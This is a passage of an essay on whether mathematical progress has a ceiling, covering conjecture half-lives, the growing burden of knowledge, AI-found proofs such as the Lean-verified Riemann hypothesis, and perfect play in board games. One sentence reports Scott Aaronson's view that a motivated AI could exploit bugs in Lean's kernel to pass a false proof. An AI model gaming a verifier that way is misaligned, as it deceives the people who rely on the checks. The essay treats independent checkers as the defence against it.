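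| Estimate | Half-life | Chance of a solution per year | Still open after 167 years | Still open after 357 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal, rounded | 100 years | 0.7% | 31% | 8% |
| Bergal, fitted | 117 years | 0.6% | 37% | 12% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 69 years | 1.0% | 19% | 3% |

Hisano and Sornette had little confidence in their estimate. Three other types of distribution fitted about as well, and in those the chance of a solution changes with a conjecture's age. They also gave a forecast for the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They put the chance of a solution by 2024 at 41%, but none came. A constant rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed. But the problem was still open in 2012, and at that rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only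 about 11%.

The choice of conjectures also distorts these estimates. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, which makes mathematics look faster. But hard problems are also more likely to become famous, since a question settled within a month rarely gets a name, and this makes mathematics look slower. Some famous conjectures may also be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms, as Gödel's incompleteness theorems allow, in which case the true curve would flatten out above zero.

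### More mathematicians, but no faster solutions

A constant rate of solution is surprising because there are now many more mathematicians. *Progress Studies in Mathematics* infers from yearly counts of new doctorates that the number of researchers has risen significantly over at least the last 50 years. If ten times as many people worked on each conjecture, and each person had the same chance of success as before, the half-life should fall to about a tenth of its previous length.

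One explanation is that the supply of conjectures grew too. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of notable conjectures grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years, which is close to the growth rate of the world's population. If the number of mathematicians grew at the same rate, each conjecture would get as much attention as before. Total solutions would rise by 2% a year, and solutions per mathematician would stay the same. But they think world population growth probably understates the growth of the profession. If the profession grew by 4% a year and total solutions still rose by 2%, solutions per mathematician would halve about every 35 years.

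How fast the number of mathematicians has grown depends on who counts as one. In *How do mathematicians publish?*, Hulek and Teschke used a database that has indexed mathematical research since 1931. The number of people publishing each year grew much faster than the number of publications, but the number of authors with more than nine papers grew much more slowly. About 44% of all authors have only one paper. Many of the additional authors may have helped with a paper or two and then left the field.

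Even if the number of famous problems solved per mathematician had really fallen, that would not show that mathematicians had become less able. Only a limited number of problems can be famous, because people can remember only so many, and most good mathematics never settles a conjecture that has a Wikipedia page.

The curve could be steady even if both the difficulty of open conjectures and the effort spent on them have risen. Mathematicians usually solve the easiest conjectures of a generation first, so the remaining ones tend to be harder, which should lower the chance of a solution as conjectures age. More mathematicians and better methods should raise that chance. If these two effects roughly cancel, the curve will look exponential.

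Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tested whether the time from conjecture to proof changed between decades. They found no significant trend among 61 conjectures proved since 1960. This is weak evidence of a constant pace because the sample leaves out every conjecture that is still open. The times also range from two years to 387, so a test on so few cases could easily miss a large change.

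Kang and colleagues also tried to measure knowledge, using an index based on how 213 million papers cite one another. The index grew roughly linearly in every discipline, including mathematics, while the number of papers grew exponentially. If the index is accurate, the average new paper adds much less knowledge than it used to. But the index doesn't take the papers' content into account, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet widely accepted.

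### The burden of knowledge

Progress per person might slow down because new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) responds to Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that one "must first climb up their backs", and that the climb gets longer as knowledge grows. Knowledge can't be handed over as quickly as a machine, because people are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate. New researchers can study for longer, which leaves less of their lives for research, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend more on colleagues.

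Jones tested this on inventors with American patents. Between 1975 and 1999 the average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. These trends are stronger evidence together than separately, because longer study should have made inventors less specialized if the amount to learn had stayed the same.

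Mathematics shows similar trends. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in these journals rose, as did the number of coauthors per article and the number of references per single-author article. Agustín-Aquino (2026), in *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, also found more collaboration. The median mathematician in his sample was four steps of coauthorship away from the prolific Paul Erdős, compared with five in an earlier survey.

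These trends have other possible causes. Email made it easier to work with people far away, and competition for space in the top journals may have delayed first publications there. Separating these causes from the burden of knowledge would require a sudden increase in what mathematicians had to know.

### What happened when Soviet mathematics became available

Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel, foreign publication and access to foreign journals, and few Western researchers read Russian. After 1990, as the Soviet Union collapsed, their results spread quickly. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet colleague then told him that scientists in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

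Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used this event as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subfields and less prominent in others, so the amount of new material to learn varied by subfield. Agrawal and his co-authors compared the three subfields with the highest ratio of Soviet to American papers, such as partial differential equations, with the three with the lowest. They used papers from 1970 to 2010, excluding any with a Soviet author so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not produce the result.

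In the Soviet-rich subfields, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the two decades before 1990 to 1.78 in the two decades after. In the Soviet-poor subfields, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. Teams grew about 8% more where there was more Soviet work to absorb. The gap between the two groups had been stable for about 20 years and began to widen only after 1990. Email cannot easily explain this, since it reached both groups at the same time.

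Other evidence fits the same explanation. Authors in Soviet-rich subfields increased their citations of Soviet work more than authors elsewhere. They also became more specialised, and the number of areas they published in fell by about 7% relative to the comparison group. The shift towards teams also appeared in Japanese journals, although few if any Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that Soviet emigrants competing for jobs pushed local mathematicians into teams. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect outside the United States.

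The effect was modest. Agrawal and colleagues roughly estimate that it accounts for 24% of the growth of teams in the Soviet-rich subfields. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they ranked all 33 subfields on a continuous scale instead of comparing groups. A sudden flood of results may also push people into teams more than the same number of results arriving over decades.

The study makes it likely that more knowledge leads to narrower experts and larger teams, but it doesn't show that this slowed mathematics. Diaconis had more to learn after 1990, but he also had access to other people's work on a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. New knowledge makes some problems easier, but it also means the field takes longer to learn, and we can't tell from the growth of teams which effect is larger.

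### Proofs too long for one reader

Some proofs have become too long for one person to check. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. The problem dates from 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken solved it in 1976. If any map needed more than four colours, there would be one with the fewest regions. Appel and Haken proved that such a map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that it could not contain any of them, so no map needs more than four colours. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and no one could have repeated it by hand.

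The proof of the classification of finite simple groups became almost as hard to check, though it relied very little on computers. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem sorts the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about a hundred authors. One early step, a theorem by Walter Feit and John Thompson, filled 255 pages, an entire journal issue, in 1963. Experts announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages.

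For results like these, mathematicians rely on work that they have not checked themselves. But a proof that is too long to check today may become easier to check later. In the 1990s another team cut the four-colour proof to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer program verifies every logical step. Specialists in group theory have spent decades rewriting the classification as a single, shorter proof. The length of a first proof is therefore weak evidence of how short the best proof could be.

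### Minds, methods and institutions

Human brains have changed very little since Fermat's time, so most of the progress in mathematics since then must have come from something other than biological change. For example, Fermat stated his Last Theorem in 1637, and generations of very able people failed to prove it. The proof that Andrew Wiles completed in 1994 relied on a conjecture from the 1950s about elliptic curves, a type of equation, and on Ken Ribet's proof in the 1980s that Fermat's theorem would follow from it. An equally talented mathematician in 1700 could not have proved the theorem this way, because those ideas did not exist. The 357-year wait is therefore better evidence that methods were missing than that human intelligence had reached a limit.

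Institutions also affect how fast mathematics advances. Borjas and Doran (2012) studied what happened to American mathematicians when Soviet mathematicians began to arrive in large numbers after 1992. Americans whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive and less likely to write outstanding papers. Some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. A likely reason is that the number of jobs and journal pages did not grow with the number of talented people. The number of theorems can therefore stay flat even when more ability is available.

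The record shows some limits on individuals. People learn slowly, die, and can pass on what they know only by teaching it again. These limits explain why mathematicians specialise and why nobody reads the whole classification proof, but they come from human biology and need not apply to every possible mind.

Even within those constraints, human mathematicians had not run out of discoveries they could understand. The sensitivity conjecture, which concerns how strongly a yes-or-no calculation can depend on single bits of its input, was open for 27 years, from 1992 until Hao Huang proved it in 2019. The main part of the proof fits on about two pages, and specialists could follow it almost at once.

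## What do AI's proofs in mathematics show about a human-level ceiling?

In July 2025, AI models reached gold-medal level at a mathematics competition for school students. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. These results refute the idea that the best human mathematicians mark the ceiling for finding proofs. They are much weaker evidence about whether a higher ceiling exists, or about work whose results no program can check.

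### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated 2025 competition problems by difficulty, from 2 (the easiest questions in an American school contest) to 9 (the hardest olympiad questions). Publicly available models solved more than 95% of the problems rated 5 or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest at level 6, with 69%, and no model had solved a problem rated 9.

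Several experimental models solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. But olympiad problems have known answers, and talented teenagers solve them within hours, so this success did not show that AI could do research. First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, was a better test. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data and gave entrants a week to solve them. AI models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help.

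Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems, rose just as quickly. When Epoch launched the benchmark's Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved before (QbitAI, September 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

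Benchmark problems have answers that people already know. The first historically significant AI proof of something nobody knew came on 20 May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, a ten-by-ten grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Erdős knew of better arrangements, but he conjectured that the number of pairs could never grow much faster than the number of points. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary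 Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

More results followed at shorter intervals. OpenAI announced ten on 1 August. In September it released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The problem is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once.

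The Riemann hypothesis, also on the Clay list, would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. To estimate the number of primes up to n, one can treat each number x as prime with probability 1/ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. For one million, this gives about 78,627 primes, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 here. Riemann's own version concerns the zeta function, whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers. He conjectured that, apart from a well-understood list of exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, so these inputs all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane.

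On 12 August 2026 Howlett reported, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis but could not prove the hypothesis itself. In October AI proved a weaker version, that the zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the line, which Quanta Magazine covered in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. On 2 December Anthropic posted Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

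### Checking 17 million lines of code

Alpöge published his proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians who use Lean rewrite their proofs as code that the software can verify. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no understanding of number theory.

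The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published for AI-generated proofs nine days before their declaration, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). The statement of the theorem must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid.

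The criteria about the statement matter because a flawless proof can prove the wrong statement, for example if its author has quietly redefined a term. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), from MIT, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

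A bug in Lean itself could still have let a false proof through. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes that bugs in Lean's kernel have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws. Several teams therefore ran checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. One checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, has been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Some older versions of the checkers could not process the file because they lacked a feature it used, but none found an error. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reports a separate set of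 checks with the same outcome in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

For most published theorems, the evidence of correctness is that a few referees read the proof once. The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis is now much stronger, even though no person has read its whole proof.

### A proof without a readable explanation

Alpöge released only a short announcement with the code. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Experts could make little sense of the announcement either. One told Quanta Magazine, for its *Transformation* series, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

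*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless outlines the argument in three stages. The first sets an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes, across very long stretches of numbers. The second shows that any zero to the right of Riemann's line would affect those sums in a way that the limit rules out. The third concludes that there are no zeros to the left either, because zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs across it.

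Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide of 22 November, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, does not prove it but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. By 28 November he had also written a 45-page guide that derives the Riemann hypothesis from three intermediate results, but readers still had to turn to the Lean code for full proofs of those results, according to 听雨 (2026), in *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

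As with the four-colour theorem, the first version of the proof was much longer than it had to be. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, about 1/230 the length of the original. It passed the same kinds of checks. Volunteers had already tried to trim the original by deleting unused code, but this could remove at most about 8%, as Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Only 6.6% of the original code belonged to the final argument. The rest built the tools for it, including many well-established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

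Claude wrote a five-page paper that solves the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins in place, its axis stays where it is. More generally, every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps some line through the origin into itself. The invariant subspace problem concerns infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which physicists use in quantum mechanics. Must every bounded linear transformation of such a space map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space? The paper constructs a counterexample, which proves that the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer checkers.

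AI proofs can therefore be readable. Part of the difference in readability may come from the questions. A single example can refute a general claim, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must rule out infinitely many possible exceptions. But the quasi-Riemann proof also established a general result, and human experts managed to understand it.

De Toffoli and Duede think formal verification leaves out what mathematicians want most from a proof, which is an understanding of why the theorem is true. For most of history, whoever proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas behind it and could pass them on to others. On their view, 17 million lines of code are a poor substitute. The complaint is fair for the proof as it stood in late November, though the rewrite suggests it may not last. It also doesn't count against the truth of the theorem. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct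 the ideas, because they "move only at biological speeds". If he is right, human understanding will lag behind the discovery of proofs, at least for a while.

### Is the best human the ceiling for finding proofs?

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans at mathematics. A claim about the ceiling can rest on a weaker premise, that in 2026 several systems exceeded the best that human mathematicians had managed without them.

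One objection is that a human, Alpöge, guided the proof. By his own account, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Only then did Claude get ahead of him. Quanta Magazine also says that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. The proof is therefore evidence about what a very good mathematician can do with an AI model. The unit-distance result is better evidence about AI alone, since Gowers thinks no human should get credit for that solution. But in either case the ceiling must be above the earlier human record, because a person and a model working together are also a system.

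Another objection is that people might well have proved the Riemann hypothesis eventually. By the half-life estimate of about a century, nearly a third of famous conjectures would still be open after 167 years, and many of those would be resolved later. Mowshowitz mentions a mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has a 940-page manuscript on a different approach, though by his own account it is far from ready and has many problems. The AI proof therefore shows that a system can find in weeks what humans had not found in 167 years, but not that the problem was beyond human minds. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

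The number of attempts could also explain part of the success. A company can run many copies of a model at once, which improves the best result much as a larger pool of players produces a better chess champion. In principle, AI could break human records this way even if most attempts were no better than a competent mathematician's. This possibility matters less for the question of a ceiling than for judging how capable each copy is, because a thousand copies sharing a task are also a system, and their combined achievements are evidence of what AI can do.

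### Failed attempts and borrowed methods

The famous successes are a minority of the attempts. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, has described the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". But he and three colleagues published a full tally for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them by trial and error. Of the 67 problems they gave it in 2025, it slightly improved on the best known result in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in 8. Each result took the team a day or two, while an expert in the relevant field might have needed months.

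The success rate was much lower on open Erdős problems. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 out of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Suppose that each attempt cost $300, whether or not it succeeded. Then the whole search cost about $106,000, and each solution cost

353 × $300 / 9 ≈ $11,800

This is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. But the nine solutions are not evidence of a general ability to solve Erdős problems, because the agent solved 2.5% of those it tried, and some of the others may have been far beyond its ability.

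All of these systems also drew on human mathematics. Gowers notes that the unit-distance solution used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, who had worked on an easier analogue of the hypothesis. The proof also relies on several large theories that number theorists developed over decades. Wiles could not have proved Fermat's Last Theorem without other people's work either, so this reliance doesn't make the achievement less real.

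The borrowing of methods between fields matters more for predictions. Human mathematicians specialise because they learn slowly, so two methods that would solve a problem together may go uncombined for decades if they belong to different fields. A model that has read the literature of both fields can try the combination at once. If most of the recent results came from such overlooked combinations, AI may be using up a limited stock of them, and progress could slow once the best ones are gone. If models are also inventing powerful new methods, those methods will create more combinations to try. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "new ideas" in the Riemann proof, but it will be hard to judge how new they are until someone explains them.

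### Solved problems do not show that progress is endless

If an AI system proves the Riemann hypothesis, any ceiling on its ability to find proofs must be at least high enough to allow that. Further solutions can raise this minimum, but no finite list of them can show that there is no ceiling. Scores on the FrontierMath benchmark are even less able to show this, because they cannot exceed 100%.

It is also hard to say how much ability has grown from one result to the next. The years a conjecture stayed open measure how hard it was for people, and AI may solve problems in a different order. Until November 2026, a sceptic could argue that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that the Riemann hypothesis was different, because for decades, before any AI could attempt it, people had named it as a warning sign of dangerously capable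 AI. This makes it a much fairer test than a problem chosen after the fact, but it is only one problem, and its solution doesn't show how much harder the next one is.

Forecasters were badly wrong about the timing. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the projected date for a proof was in the 2040s in July 2026 and still 2035 shortly before the announcement. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a problem is many years from being solved, but not to think that every problem will be solved, since some questions have no proof or disproof.

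The next famous test is P versus NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, December 2026). Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A proof would have to show that no algorithm can solve certain problems quickly, including algorithms that nobody has thought of yet.

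Aaronson called P versus NP the "Final Boss" of mathematics on the day of the Riemann announcement. In a blog post of 25 November 2026, after a series of AI results in theoretical computer science, he wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, disagrees. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he writes that he also believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

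Fortnow's reason has some force. The Riemann proof had Stepanov's argument as a model, while complexity theorists have shown that several of their standard methods cannot settle P versus NP. But people would also see no promising approach shortly before an AI found one they had missed. Aaronson's feeling reflects the speed of recent results on other problems, which is an uncertain guide to this one. Prediction markets reacted even more strongly than he did, with the odds of a resolution before 2028 rising from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction.

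The two men disagree about how hard P versus NP is, and neither view implies that intelligence has or lacks an upper bound. The problem could stay open for decades because it is exceptionally difficult, because AI has reached a plateau, or because people have stopped funding attempts to solve it. Even if an AI solves it next year, there may be harder problems that no system can solve.

### Work that no program can check

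A mechanical checker makes an unreliable system much more useful. On the problems that Epoch rated 6, GPT-5 often failed, but it solved each one at least once in four tries. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability 1/4 and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct proof in ten attempts is

1 − (3/4)^10 ≈ 0.94

If a program can pick out the correct proof from ten attempts, the system as a whole succeeds 94% of the time. Without a checker, the user has to work out which of the ten to trust, when most are wrong. Aaronson observes that people have retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that came with one.

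People can check AI's proofs, but it takes skill and time. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about a method for finding the minimum of a function. The model kept producing incorrect proofs. Ryu checked each one, kept the parts that were right and fed them back to the model, which few users could have done. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős problems, complains of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will.

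Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. That seems a reasonable guess about which fields will see similar progress. Software often comes with tests, and a chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A historical interpretation, a peace plan or a company's ten-year strategy has no such test. Judging one may take years, and people may still disagree afterwards. AI could still become very good at such work, but machine-checked proofs are weak evidence that it will.

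Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result is new. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced that an AI model had solved an open Erdős problem. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977. Ten days later, they had a solution to a different problem, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

Lean also can't be used to judge whether a question was worth asking. Riemann and Erdős posed the problems that made AI mathematics famous, and Bloom had to work out what some of Erdős's vaguer questions meant. In one case from October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg and his colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for large values of a quantity in networks that describe ways to shuffle objects. When they studied the program it wrote, they realised that the networks contained enormous hypercubes, cubes of many dimensions, which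 specialists had overlooked for 50 years. AlphaEvolve had produced the pattern, but people recognised what it was and why it mattered. This is one example from a system that is more than a year old, so it doesn't show that AI cannot choose good problems.

The evidence on how well AI explains its proofs is also mixed. Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's site, says that current models are clearly better at mathematics than he is, but he finds his own final proofs simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, called a Google system's proof of a special case "very elegant, correct, beautifully written", and it showed him and his colleagues how the general argument should work. No agreed score exists for clear explanations or fruitful questions, so nobody can chart progress in either the way Epoch charts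 solved problems.

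## What happens to progress in games that have a perfect way to play?

Board games such as checkers, Hex and chess have a limit to how well anyone can play, whereas nobody knows whether there is a limit to the theorems that an AI system could prove. Programs have reached the limit in checkers and on small Hex boards. In Hex, progress continued at a steady rate almost until programs reached it. Chess engines are still improving, and estimates of how much more they can improve differ enormously.

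### Why perfect play exists

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one or two counters can take them all and win. A player who faces three has to leave one or two, and so loses to a competent opponent. A player who faces four or five can leave three and win. The same reasoning shows that, with perfect play, the player to move loses if the number of counters is a multiple of three and wins otherwise. A child who knows this can play as well as any superintelligence by leaving a multiple of three whenever possible.

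The same method works in principle for any two-player game that has no luck or hidden information and must end after finitely many moves. Chess qualifies because its rules end any game that goes too long without a capture or pawn move. The method starts with the final positions, whose results are known, and works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. All other positions are drawn. A perfect player never makes a move that worsens their result, such as one that turns a draw into a loss.

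This argument proves that perfect play exists but doesn't show what it is. The first player can always win at Hex, for example, but nobody knows how to do so on large boards.

### How researchers solved checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to label one by one. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) describe how they found the result of perfect play without labeling them all. The project began in 1989 and used over 200 processors at its peak.

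They worked backwards from the end of the game, calculating the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They also searched forwards from the start until they reached positions whose results they knew. The forward search could skip most of the game because proving that Black can always draw requires only one good move for Black in each position, as long as the plan works against every possible reply by White. A similar proof covers White. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, or about one in every five million possible positions.

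Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The team's program, Chinook, now has a strategy that never loses from the standard starting position, so no future player can beat it, however intelligent.

Grandmasters had suspected for decades that checkers was a draw. The best, Marion Tinsley, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. His record suggests that he was close to perfect play, although his opponents may have failed to punish some of his mistakes. But according to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, masters believed for 97 years that White would always win from a certain position, until the program Chinook disproved this in less than a second.

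### Approaching the ceiling in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) produced a clean curve of performance against effort for the game Hex, which the history of checkers doesn't provide. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex suited the experiment because a researcher can make the game harder by enlarging the board.

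Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games to determine their Elo ratings. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero, which gave every weaker player a negative rating.

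For each amount of compute (the number of calculations used in training), Jones recorded the best rating any model achieved. With very little compute, the models played no better than random. Beyond a certain point, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, until the best models matched MoHex at a rating of zero. More compute after that made no difference.

Before it flattened, the curve was close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Jones tried several formulas and chose one in which the line keeps its full slope until perfect play and then goes flat. The real data level off somewhat more gradually, but there was no long slowdown before the ceiling. At 500 points below perfect play, the curve was still about as steep as before, and reaching perfect play took only ten times more compute.

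On the straight part of the curve, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones noticed that a simpler game has the same property. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a 2/3 chance of holding the highest. Records keep being broken in a growing pool of competitors for the same reason. Perhaps a Hex program also samples strategies in proportion to its compute and plays the best one it finds, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

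The number-drawing game also shows that a straight line in Elo can be misleading. If all the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the best draw can never exceed 1. Yet a player with ten times as many draws as their opponent always wins 10 games out of 11, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. Ratings therefore rise by 400 points with every tenfold increase in draws, without end, while the best draw only gets closer to 1. In Hex the rise does end, because once both players have found a perfect strategy, neither can gain by searching further.

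Jones predicted ceilings in another way. Perfect play needed about seven times more compute with each step up in board size, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 took 7^6, or about 118,000, times as much. Curves fitted to small boards accurately predicted those for larger ones. He could do this because he already knew where the ceiling was on the small boards. The experiment covers only one game and one training method, and Jones wonders whether progress would be as smooth in a game with more complicated rules.

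### How strong is perfect chess?

Chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time. People have tried to estimate the rating of a perfect player instead.

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, extended his method of judging players by their moves. He compared the ratings of players between 2,200 and 2,700 with the average size of their errors, as measured by the engine Rybka 3. The points lay near a straight line:

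rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error

An average error of zero therefore corresponds to a rating of 3,571. But that figure comes from extending the line nearly 900 points beyond the strongest players in the data. Zero error also means only that Rybka would have scored no other move higher, and Rybka was far from perfect.

Regan's other argument doesn't rely on Rybka. If a player rated 2,800 could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, the opponent's rating could not exceed 3,600. In general, a player who draws a fraction f of the games and loses the rest has an expected score of f/2. By the Elo formula, the opponent is then ahead by

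400 × log10((2 − f) / f)

For f = 1/50, the lead is 798 points. But nobody knows how often a strong human would draw. If they drew one game in a thousand, the lead would be 1,320 points and the perfect player's rating would be about 4,100.

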